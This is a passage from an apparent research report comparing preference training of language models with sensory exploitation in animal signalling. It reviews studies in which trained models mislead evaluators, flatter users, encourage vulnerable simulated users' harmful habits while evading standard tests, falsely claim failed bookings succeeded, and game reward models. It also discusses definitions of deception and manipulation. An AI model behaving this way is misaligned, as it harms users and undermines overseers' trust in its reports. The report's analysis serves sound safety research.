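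Chandna and colleagues re-examined only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. In programming, the code cut off only about a third of the puzzles, so lost information is a weaker explanation there. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. The programming result has a more basic problem, because Wen and colleagues built the evaluators' habit of running a few simple tests into the reward, so the training was bound to favour programs that exploited that habit.

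The human judgements are still valid. People accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models because of features that the training had produced. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding plausibility without checking truth can teach a small model to mislead hurried but competent people. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary preference training has that effect. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so it is also unclear how much a longer look would have helped.

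*Machine Bullshit* (2025), the closest later evidence, measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an assistant. After RLHF, the harm from paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, nearly doubled. But weasel words misled people less after training, and empty rhetoric had about the same effect as before.

### Training on users' feedback

Paid evaluators have one advantage over ordinary users, which is that the model usually knows nothing about them. It can learn what persuades evaluators on average, but it can't adapt its answer to the particular person who will rate it. A chatbot often knows a good deal about its user, from the conversation or from stored notes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when such users supply the ratings. (Micah Carroll, who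 co-led this work, later advised on the re-examination of Wen and colleagues' experiment.)

The users were simulated. In each round, a model held thousands of short conversations, and another language model, instructed to take the user's point of view, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The model trained on both groups before the next round. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. It initially behaved well in nearly every setting.

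| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that turned out to be enjoyable | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

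The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments every simulated user rewarded these replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value being told a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users sensible and gave the rest background notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost approval from the other 98%, so the best strategy was to tell the two groups apart. In a further test the model identified the vulnerable users even when they were not described as gullible.

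This kind of targeting is hard to detect. The models' scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with users or flatter them) often barely changed. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared. Such tests check how a model behaves with typical users, and this model behaved well with them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o mini filter out conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned a subtler way to earn the same approval, which was to steer users away from booking.

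A simulation can show that a training method will find a weakness if users have it, even when the model starts out safe and few users are affected. It can't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, or how reliably the model could identify them, and Williams and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate this. Parts of their settings were also contrived, since the booking tool consistently failed and the risky choices led to better ratings later in the conversation.

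In three of the four settings, the simulated user was a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model that the main experiments trained. Some of the learned behaviour may also, therefore, have suited that model's quirks rather than any human weakness. Testing this directly would mean training on feedback from real vulnerable people, which Williams and colleagues thought would be costly and raise ethical problems.

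### The GPT-4o update

Six months after that work appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it had trained partly on feedback from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot praised almost any idea uncritically and supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

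OpenAI explained the failure twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, so the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, it admitted that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

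According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and the ratings for 20%, the flattering answer gains:

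0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

Training then discourages flattery. With weights of 60% and 40%, the gain is +0.2, and the same training encourages flattery, although neither signal has changed.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial couldn't reveal the problem because it relied largely on the kind of approval that had probably caused it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it. The company has since called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

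Of the three cases, this is the only one in which a company trained a widely used product on real users' ratings. It is also the least controlled, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company released no measurements and wrote both accounts itself within days of the event. It said only that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens broadly.

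*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards. The average reward for sycophantic answers can therefore be a misleading guide to whether training will increase sycophancy.

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 2. Half of the agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0, and the other half are charming and score 3, so agreement averages only 1.5. These numbers are invented, but the idealised formula for preference training gives the following shares:

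| β (weight of the penalty for drift) | Share of answers that agree with the mistake after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | 49% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 79% |

Light training reduces agreement slightly because answers that agree score lower on average. Heavier training depends mostly on the few best-scoring answers, which are charming ones that agree, so agreement rises. A developer who checked only whether evaluators preferred agreement on average would have expected it to fall.

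### How flattery affects people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested whether flattering answers influence people who discuss personal conflicts with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why people were less willing to make amends.

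Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined more everyday uses with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They gave it instructions that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also used it without any such instructions. One test measured its accuracy after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed a wrong answer.

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view on a survey | Accurate under pressure |
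|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the model. In another, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them using one version's comments. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, which may already have been agreeable enough for most people.

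The ratings don't show that people dislike accuracy. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions, whereas the participants discussed matters of opinion or asked for help with an email. They may have disliked the disagreement or how the objective version expressed it. A developer who trained on such ratings would still push the model towards the less accurate versions.

The version people talked to had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their final emails, which another language model graded. But each version had only about 50 participants per study, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. People who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who talked to the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain also cite earlier work by Rathje and colleagues, in which sycophantic conversations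 about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

Some harms of sycophantic advice may appear only over time, and a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation can't measure those. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. One of them followed people who received advice over a longer period from a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or from no model. The paper reports that sycophantic advice made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding.

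People could discount flattery if they recognised it, but *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence from Noshin and colleagues that users are unlikely to notice it. Telling them may not be enough either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label and found that the labels changed what people thought of the model, but not how much its advice influenced them.

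## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

Basolo's four criteria for animals also apply to language models, with small changes. The trained model takes the place of the living species, and the same model before preference training takes the place of the ancestor. A case meets all four if trained models show a feature that evaluators favour and select for, if earlier versions lacked it or showed less of it, if evaluators favoured it before any model had trained on their choices, and if a known bias predicts that particular feature.

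| Case | Feature present and favoured | Absent or weaker before | Preference came first | Known bias predicts it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog's chuck | Yes | Probably | Not shown | In part | The ear's tuning predicts a liking for low chucks over high ones, but females of related species without chucks did not favour calls that had them. |
| Yellow tail band | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Fish whose own males lack the band bite it like food, and the females prefer males painted with one. |
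| Longer answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Voters favoured longer answers that people had written for other people, but those answers may also have been better. |
| Confident answers | Yes | Yes | Weak evidence | In part | Preference data show a mild dislike of hedging but no liking for claims of certainty. |
| Fluent, formatted answers | Yes | Not shown | For fluency only | In part | Ease of reading made statements more believable in 1999, but the evidence on headings and emoji comes from votes on chatbots. |
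| Reward models' unintended preferences | In part | Yes | Yes | No | One reward model favoured triple spaces, which no sampled answer contained, and only a search revealed it. |
| Wrong or harmful answers | Yes | Yes | For programs only | In part | Wen and colleagues observed how evaluators test programs before they trained on that habit, but the evidence on flattery comes from ratings of chatbots. |

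Language models are easier to study than frogs in one respect. Ron had to estimate what the frogs' ancestors were like, whereas a developer can save a copy of a model before preference training and test it directly. Nobody can save an earlier copy of the evaluators, so it is still hard to show that their preference existed before the outputs that exploit it.

The evidence that evaluators' bias came before the outputs that exploit it is strongest for length. In the programming experiment the order is certain, but only because the researchers wrote the evaluators' habit into the reward themselves. For flattery, Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that existing human preference data favoured answers that matched the user's views, but the people who gave those preferences were probably already judging answers written by models.

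The evidence on formatting, and much of the evidence on confidence, shows only that trained models have these features and that people or reward models favour them. It does not show that the preference came first, and the frog research had the same gap. People may have come to expect headings because chatbots use so many of them. In that case, the preference and the feature developed together, as the chuck and the preference for it may have done. Researchers could test this with readers who have seen little chatbot text, or with preferences recorded before chatbots were common.

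Within a single training run, a reward model's preferences always come before the outputs that exploit them, because developers train the reward model before they use it. This order doesn't show when people acquired the same preferences, or whether people have them.

### Earlier comparisons

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the closest earlier comparison in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, though they don't start from sensory exploitation. They use one account, which they call proxy failure, for both sexual signals and machine learning. A "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy, an imperfect measure of the goal. In 1902, for instance, French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and paid a bounty for each tail. People began to breed rats for their tails, and tailless rats appeared around the city. In mate choice,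 the choosing sex is the regulator, and a display such as the peacock's tail is the proxy for a fit mate.

John and colleagues argue that using a proxy in this way creates pressure that makes it a worse measure of the goal, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. In one of their examples, females of some bird and fish species prefer redder males. The red comes from carotenoid pigments, which many biologists regard as a sign of good condition. But some male fish make other pigments, which may take fewer resources to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without more pigment. Females can't always tell what produces the colour.

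Their account best fits cases where a measure tracks a goal at first and later stops tracking it, as length did when longer answers stopped being more informative. Sensory exploitation also covers preferences that never tracked anything useful in the setting where senders exploit them, such as the reward model's bias toward triple spaces.

One commentary written in response objects that words such as "goal" and "agent" are misleading for such a wide range of systems, and instead describes proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control. *Against proxy*, a philosophical paper, accepts the term but points out that proxies usefully let people make decisions when their real values are too complicated to measure. It therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

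Other comparisons partly overlap with this one. Mishra's informal essay *Supernormal stimuli from birds to bots* (2025) applies to chatbots the idea, drawn from animals, that an exaggerated stimulus can draw a stronger response than the real thing. Beavers, for example, respond more vigorously to recordings of running water than to a flowing stream. *Processing Bias* (2019) instead applies research on human aesthetics to animals to extend sensory drive. It argues that selection favours signals that convey information using little metabolic energy, which links animal displays to people's preference for text that is easy to read.

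### Three predictions

If preference training resembles sensory exploitation, features that evaluators favour should grow beyond the point where they are useful. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model's answers vary in length around an average m with standard deviation s, following a bell curve, and each extra token adds k to the score. If nothing else affects the score, the idealised formula for preference training gives:

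new average length = m + k × s² / β

Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and the bonus is 0.002 per token. The new average is 250 tokens when β, the weight on the penalty for drift, is 0.1, and 300 when β is 0.05. The formula doesn't include the length that would serve the reader best. The penalty limits the growth, much as biting limits how showy a male fish can be, but it depends on how the model wrote before, not on what readers need.

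The evidence from language models supports this prediction fairly well. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, training more than doubled the length of answers, which accounted for nearly all the gain in reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models earn high scores without doing what their developers intended, says they most often do so through writing style, especially length. It also describes a newer variant in models that reason before they answer, which may start to repeat thoughts or correct themselves needlessly when developers reward them for accurate and consistent reasoning. Exaggeration isn't inevitable, though. Kamo's rebuilt bird networks accepted the longer tail less often than the correct one, and a reward model could likewise favour a moderate amount of some feature.

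A second prediction is that one bias should favour different features in different models, just as a pre-existing bias in animals can favour different traits in different lineages. For example, a general preference for answers that seem thorough might reward extra length in one model and invented details in another. Both features raise scores, but nobody has shown that they exploit the same bias. Researchers could test this directly by training several different language models against one reward model and comparing what each learned to do.

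Reward models also differ from one another, which complicates such a test. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents tools for inspecting reward models, found that ArmoRM rewarded confident wording and heavy formatting, while a Skywork model penalised both. Each result rests on only two pairs of answers, so the results are weak evidence of how much reward models vary.

The third prediction comes from the chase-away model, in which resistance from receivers leads to new exaggeration by senders. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, provide the best evidence for something similar. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They did four training runs with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

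| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

The model wrote less, as intended, but it also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and its sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

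Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to features such as length and confidence going together in the reward, so that suppressing one shifts the pressure onto another. But hedging takes words, and a model under pressure to be brief might drop its hedges even if the reward model didn't favor confidence. This second explanation becomes more likely if the Skywork model in this experiment gives confident wording lower scores, as the one in *reward-lens* seemed to. Someone could test the two explanations by repeating the training with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence and seeing whether confidence still rises.

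In either case the result differs from the chase-away model, in which males respond to resistance with a larger version of the same trait. John and colleagues call that "escalation" and use "elaboration" for modifying old signals or adding new ones. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, which steered users away from booking once a filter had removed its lies, is also closer to elaboration. Neither experiment shows a language model overcoming a penalty on a feature by producing more of it.

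### Who pays for a mistake

A female fish suffers the consequences of her own mistakes, so selection can make females harder to fool. John and colleagues describe this as one of the forces that keep signals honest. Preference training lacks this force because the person who rates an answer is often not the person who relies on it. A paid rater who prefers a confidently worded wrong answer rarely learns that it misled anyone, and the misled readers usually have no part in the training.

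This difference changes the comparison's prediction. Raters who lose nothing when an output exploits their biases have no reason to become more resistant, so a feature can keep growing until a developer intervenes or the penalty for drift stops it.

Using readers as raters only partly aligns the ratings with readers' interests. *Technological folie à deux*, which applies the idea of proxy failure to chatbots and mental health, argues that behaviour tuned to win a thumbs-up may work against a person's long-term wellbeing.

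Developers do suffer some of the harm, since users complain or leave, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. But a developer who acts alone may lose out. John and colleagues mention Princeton University's attempt to stop grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy. Similarly, a developer who made its model plainer and less agreeable could fall in leaderboard rankings if competitors did not do the same.

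### Correcting the evaluator

Developers can inspect a reward model, change its training data or subtract a bias from its scores, whereas a male frog cannot inspect or retune a female's ear. These corrections could replace the resistance that raters lack, and they can work within weeks instead of many generations. How well they work is harder to establish than it seems.

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of answers. A language model trained with the corrected scores then writes answers unlike those, and the correction may fail on them. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing length bias, using five reward models to select the best of several answers. On questions from AlpacaEval, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same question, four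 of the reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of those the new bias was stronger than the original. On mathematics questions, all five favoured longer answers.

They also prove a more general result. In their mathematical example, four different starting models receive the same corrected reward, and every measurement on the fixed collection is identical. After training, the correction succeeds cleanly in the first model, improves the second but increases a different bias, replaces one bias with another in the third, and only lowers quality in the fourth. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the collection would not help distinguish these outcomes. The proof also bears on the prediction about different features because it shows, though only in an idealised setting, that one reward can lead different models to different habits.

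The proposed remedy is to test the answers a model gives after training with the corrected reward, measuring other features as well as the one being corrected. None of the 30 published works surveyed on correcting such biases had done this fully, and even a full test would cover only the features someone thought to measure.

The reward model also adds a second receiver, separate from the human evaluators. A female's ear and brain belong to one animal, and selection acts on them together. A reward model can give high scores to features that people don't favour, so a language model trained on those scores can learn habits that please no one. It is hard to imagine an equivalent in courtship.

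### Reward and fitness

Language models don't reproduce, which might seem to end the comparison. But the arithmetic of selection doesn't require parents and offspring. In a simple model of evolution, a trait's share of the population changes from one generation to the next as follows:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

The idealised formula for preference training has the same form as the formula for selection, with exp(score / β) in place of fitness. If half the males in a population have an ornament and leave three times as many offspring as the others, 75% of the next generation will have it. If half of a model's answers have a feature that adds 0.11 to the score, and β is 0.1, about 75% will have it after training. John and colleagues find the results of selection and of incentives strikingly similar.

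A more important difference is what counts towards success. An animal's fitness reflects all the disadvantages of its display, such as the predators it attracts and the energy it uses, whereas a language model's reward reflects only what the evaluator notices and scores. A false statement that nobody checks does not lower the reward, and neither does wasting the reader's time, so ornament may be penalised less in answers than in animals. The handicap principle explains honest signals by the burden they place on the sender, so it gives little reason to expect honesty from a language model.

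Fisher's runaway process also has no direct equivalent, because a language model doesn't pass on its evaluator's preferences. A loose parallel occurs when developers build a language model and its reward model from the same starting model, because both may inherit the same biases.

Some supposed biases are sound guides to quality, as when raters who can't check the facts avoid hedged answers that are in fact wrong more often. This limits the comparison less than it seems to, because animal biases can be useful too. A female lamprey that follows a male's odour usually finds a mate. The problem is more serious for remedies, because correcting for a bias can also remove credit for content.

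### When the sender shapes the evaluator

A language model can help shape its own evaluator in preference training, whereas a male frog's call doesn't shape the hearing of the female who hears it. Raters often compare answers that the language model wrote, and the reward model learns from their choices. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examines what can follow from this. The data record which answer a rater preferred but not why. If a model's better answers also tend to share some unrelated feature, raters who care only about quality will keep choosing answers that have it, and the reward model may learn to favour the feature itself.

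Hahm and colleagues tested this by building models whose better answers carried such a feature. Preference training raised the feature's frequency from about a fifth of answers to nearly all. Yet when two answers had similar content, the language model that judged them usually ranked the one without the feature higher. When answers with and without the feature were about equally good, selecting the highest-scoring ones did not make the feature more common.

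The feature accompanies quality first and the reward model's preference for it follows, which reverses the order that Basolo's criteria require. Some theories of ornaments describe the same sequence, with the ornament beginning as a mark of good health or good genes. A researcher who finds a preference in a reward model therefore can't assume that it arose independently of the language model, even if the reward model was finished before the final training began.

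Using someone else's reward model doesn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four such models that did not favour the feature, but these also selected more answers with it, because those answers were better. The other remedies they tried either failed to stop the feature spreading or held back the improvement in quality.

The mechanism needs no intention or awareness of training, although the word "tampering" suggests a plan. How often it operates in practice is unknown. Hahm and colleagues created the link between the feature and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. When they used the resulting preference data to train two models without the link, the feature still became more common, but much less so, rising from 10% to 21% of answers in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other.

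## When exploiting a bias is deceptive and when it is persuasion

A signal can exploit a bias without deceiving anyone. For example, a friendly opening line may raise an answer's rating without making anyone believe anything false. An invented statistic may also raise the rating, but it does so because people believe it. Both are persuasion in the broad sense, since both change what a receiver believes or does. Much persuasion is welcome, as when a doctor talks a patient into taking a medicine that works. Deception and manipulation are narrower categories, and biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what counts as either.

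In everyday speech, deception requires intent. That requirement is hard to apply to a fish's tail, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a language model intends anything. Most of the definitions that follow are therefore functional, which means they depend on what a trait does to the receiver and how the sender gains from it, not on intent.

### From manipulation to deception

In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs challenged the view that animals communicate mainly for mutual benefit. According to *Mimicry, Camouflage and Perceptual Exploitation* (Font, 2018), they argued that communication is about manipulation and that lying should be the rule, because the interests of senders and receivers rarely coincide. The evidence since then has mostly contradicted this prediction. Signals are usually honest, probably because receivers stop responding to signals that mislead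 them too often.

"Manipulation" in this sense covers almost every signal. An honest courtship display manipulates a female as much as a false one does if it changes her behaviour to the male's advantage. The idea helps explain why signals evolve, but it can't separate deceptive signals from the rest.

William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki offered a narrower definition in a 2005 book on animal communication. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapted it to language models. A signal is deceptive when three things hold:

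1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a sender.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

A female fish that approaches a male's yellow tail band to eat it fits this definition. Her response would be appropriate if the band indicated a larva, but there is no larva, and the male gains because she is now beside him.

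Kenton and colleagues changed Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception in one way, by including the withholding of a signal. Searcy and Nowicki had left it out because animals that are fighting or choosing mates aren't expected to cooperate. People do expect an AI assistant to cooperate, so the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations that learned to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice could count as deceptive.

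The requirement that the sender benefits separates deception from error. A model that gives a wrong date and gains nothing from it has made an error. Biologists have to infer benefit from fitness, which is hard to measure, but developers know what they reward a model for and can check whether a response raises that reward.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, use a similar definition, which the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed in 1986, but they measure benefit by the goals in the model's instructions. They had 18 models play simple games for points against another player. In the main version, the model chose A or B and sent the other player a message about its choice, and then the other player chose. Every model misrepresented its choice in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more when it could win them points.

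A confident wrong answer to a factual question is not deception on Taylor and Bergen's measure, because the user wants the right answer and a wrong one doesn't serve the instruction. But it can be deception on Kenton and colleagues' measure if confident wrong answers earned a high reward in training. The training reward is the better measure for features that spread because evaluators liked them, since it explains why those features are there.

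*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of the field, adds a formal definition that compares the receiver's belief with the model's own and doesn't require the receiver's belief to be false. If a model's internal probability for an answer is 60% but it writes that it is certain, it could deceive a reader even if the answer is right. This definition suits cases of false confidence well, but it assumes that models have beliefs, which is nearly as controversial as assuming that they have intentions. Elsewhere, the survey describes deception simply as causing false beliefs.

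### Deception as copying

*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) starts with animals that resemble something else. A harmless dronefly has stripes like a honeybee's, and predators that avoid bees avoid it too. Biologists call the honeybee the "model", but "original" is clearer in a discussion of language models. In Artiga and Paternotte's account, a trait is deceptive if its function is to give the receiver a false representation by partly copying an original that would cause the same representation.

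A representation here means any internal state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. An insect can have one without concepts or anything like human beliefs. For example, females of the predatory firefly *Photuris* copy the flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*. A *Photinus* male responds as he would to a mate, and the *Photuris* female eats him.

Lies fit the same pattern, because a liar's sentence copies what an honest speaker would say. The copy doesn't need a specific original. The caterpillar of one moth looks like a snake but not like any particular species of snake, and a liar can say something nobody has said before. Similarly, a made-up reference in a chatbot's answer can copy the general form of a real reference without copying any specific one.

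This definition doesn't mention costs or benefits. Font agrees that deception need not harm the receiver and defines it as an error of perception, such as mistaking one thing for another. (Font reserves the word "functional" for definitions that require a cost to the receiver, which is not how Kenton and colleagues or Artiga and Paternotte use it.)

But they disagree about signals that hide the truth. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste bad and look alike, so a bird that learns to avoid one avoids both. Font counts the bird's failure to tell them apart as an error, and so as deception. Artiga and Paternotte don't, because the bird has only failed to learn which butterfly it is looking at and has formed no false representation.

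They have a good reason for requiring falsehood. An earlier version of their theory used the concept of "misinformative" states, which the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis criticized. If a state is misinformative whenever it makes something untrue seem more probable, almost any vague signal is deceptive. Seeing a monarch butterfly, for instance, makes it more probable that a viceroy is present.

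The same disagreement applies to omissions. If a reader already believes that an investment is safe, an answer that omits the risks helps maintain a false belief, which Artiga and Paternotte count as deception. If the reader has no opinion, the omission only leaves them uninformed. Kenton and colleagues would be more willing to count both cases as deception. In practice the difference may be small, because someone who asks for the advantages and disadvantages of an investment usually assumes that the answer includes the main ones, and that assumption is false if the answer leaves out the largest risk.

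### A signal that is only more stimulating

Suppose a male frog's call is better tuned to the female's ear than his rivals' calls. She approaches, finds a male of her own species and mates with him. His call stimulated her more than the others did, but it conveyed no false information.

Dawkins and Krebs would call this manipulation. Under Searcy and Nowicki's definition it isn't deception, because there is no X that turns out to be untrue. Artiga and Paternotte would also say it isn't deception, since the call copies nothing and causes no false representation. Font describes such cases as perceptual exploitation, in which the signal suits a bias and the receiver makes no error. But *Deception in plants* (Schaefer and Ruxton, 2009) treats mimicry and the exploitation of perceptual biases as two ways flowers deceive pollinators.

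An Australian crab spider shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. The spider sits on flowers and reflects far more ultraviolet light than the petals do, so it stands out to honeybees. Bees prefer flowers with strongly contrasting markings, and flowers with a spider attract more of them than flowers without one. Font presents this as a well-documented case of perceptual exploitation, which would mean that the bee has made no error, even though the spider can catch and kill it.

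But Font also says the bee's preference probably helps it find food. In that case, the bee's response would be appropriate if the contrast meant a good flower, but it leads the bee to a predator and benefits the spider. That comes very close to Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception. Whether it counts as deception depends on whether the bee takes the markings to mean food or is simply drawn to contrast.

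Artiga and Paternotte mention a theory of representation that could help, on which an internal state represents whatever the mechanism behind it has the function of detecting. If bees evolved or learned to approach contrast because it was associated with nectar, the bee's state means something like "food here", which is false when the contrast comes from a spider. If the attraction is only a by-product of how the bee's eyes work, the state may not represent anything, in which case it cannot be false. Whether the signal is deceptive could therefore depend on how the bias arose.

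That history is often unknown. Many snakes wriggle their tail tips to attract lizards, and biologists have traditionally described this as imitating an insect. Font thinks it equally likely that the lizards don't mistake the tail for anything and just approach small things that wriggle. If lizards then became choosier, selection would favour tails that looked more like prey. This could produce a tail like that of the Iranian spider-tailed viper, which has what look like a spider's body and legs. Schaefer and Ruxton likewise suggest that exploiting a bias may come first and mimicry later, because exploitation is less constrained.

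Resemblance alone is weak evidence of deception. In *Alternative explanations for apparent mimicry*, Ruxton and Schaefer (2011) discuss a carnivorous pitcher plant that shares some scents with flowers. Other researchers had concluded that it mimics flowers to attract insects. Ruxton and Schaefer reply that the pitchers do offer nectar, and that flowers and pitchers may have evolved the same scents independently because those scents attract nectar-feeding insects. Mimicry requires a signal to resemble a specific original closely enough for insects to confuse the two, whereas exploiting a bias requires only that insects generalise from past rewards.

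A chatbot's answer may likewise resemble an expert's because both use headings and plain sentences that help readers. Anyone who calls the resemblance deceptive would have to show that readers infer expertise from it and that the expertise is missing.

### Manipulation as a third category

A chatbot could wear down a user's objections with praise, or make a user feel guilty for ending a conversation, without saying anything false. Kenton and colleagues treat such tactics separately, as manipulation. They describe three philosophical accounts of it, none of which covers every case. In the first, manipulation bypasses a person's rational deliberation. In the second, it is trickery that gives the person a faulty belief, desire or emotion. That definition doesn't obviously include peer pressure or emotional blackmail. In the third, manipulation is pressure that penalizes refusal, which includes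 those two tactics but leaves out many tricks.

Kenton and colleagues combine the three by calling a model's communication manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the model, and does so because their deliberation was bypassed, their mental state was faulty or they were pressured. They accept that this definition is very broad. It may include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, and jokes that work by briefly causing a false belief. They would still rather know about all such cases, even harmless ones. A broad definition makes sense for a safety check, but it is less helpful for deciding whether an answer is unfair to its reader.

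The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a test that depends less on how the influence works and more on whether people would endorse the resulting belief or choice under better conditions, such as having the relevant information and enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from beliefs they would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from choices they would endorse. A smoker who quits after seeing the pictures would probably endorse that choice on reflection, so the pictures would not count as manipulative. A user who keeps up a harmful habit because a chatbot encouraged it probably would not endorse that choice, so the encouragement would count as manipulative.

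Tarsney's test fits many intuitions about persuasion, but applying it requires estimating what people would endorse in conditions they aren't in. People may also disagree after considering the same information, and additional information could come from a biased source.

Kenton and colleagues warn that preference training may reward a model for manipulating people into giving better feedback. Human ratings can discourage manipulation only if the raters resist it. Kenton and colleagues suggest having one person talk to the model and another judge the conversation. That should help against flattery aimed at a particular user, but it would help less against features that exploit a bias most people share, because the judge would probably share it too.

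### Four questions

No single test in these works separates all the cases in the earlier sections. The following four questions are this report's own synthesis of those works.

1. *Does the feature lead the receiver to take something as so?* This comes from the emphasis on representation in Artiga and Paternotte and on perceptual error in Font. A feature that is merely pleasant may not do so.
2. *Is it false?* Searcy and Nowicki require this, and so do Artiga and Paternotte.
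3. *Did selection or training reward the feature for that effect?* This combines the sender's benefit in Kenton and colleagues' definition with the idea of function in Artiga and Paternotte's.
4. *Would the response survive disclosure?* If receivers knew how the feature worked and why it was there, would they stand by their response? This is a simpler version of Tarsney's test.

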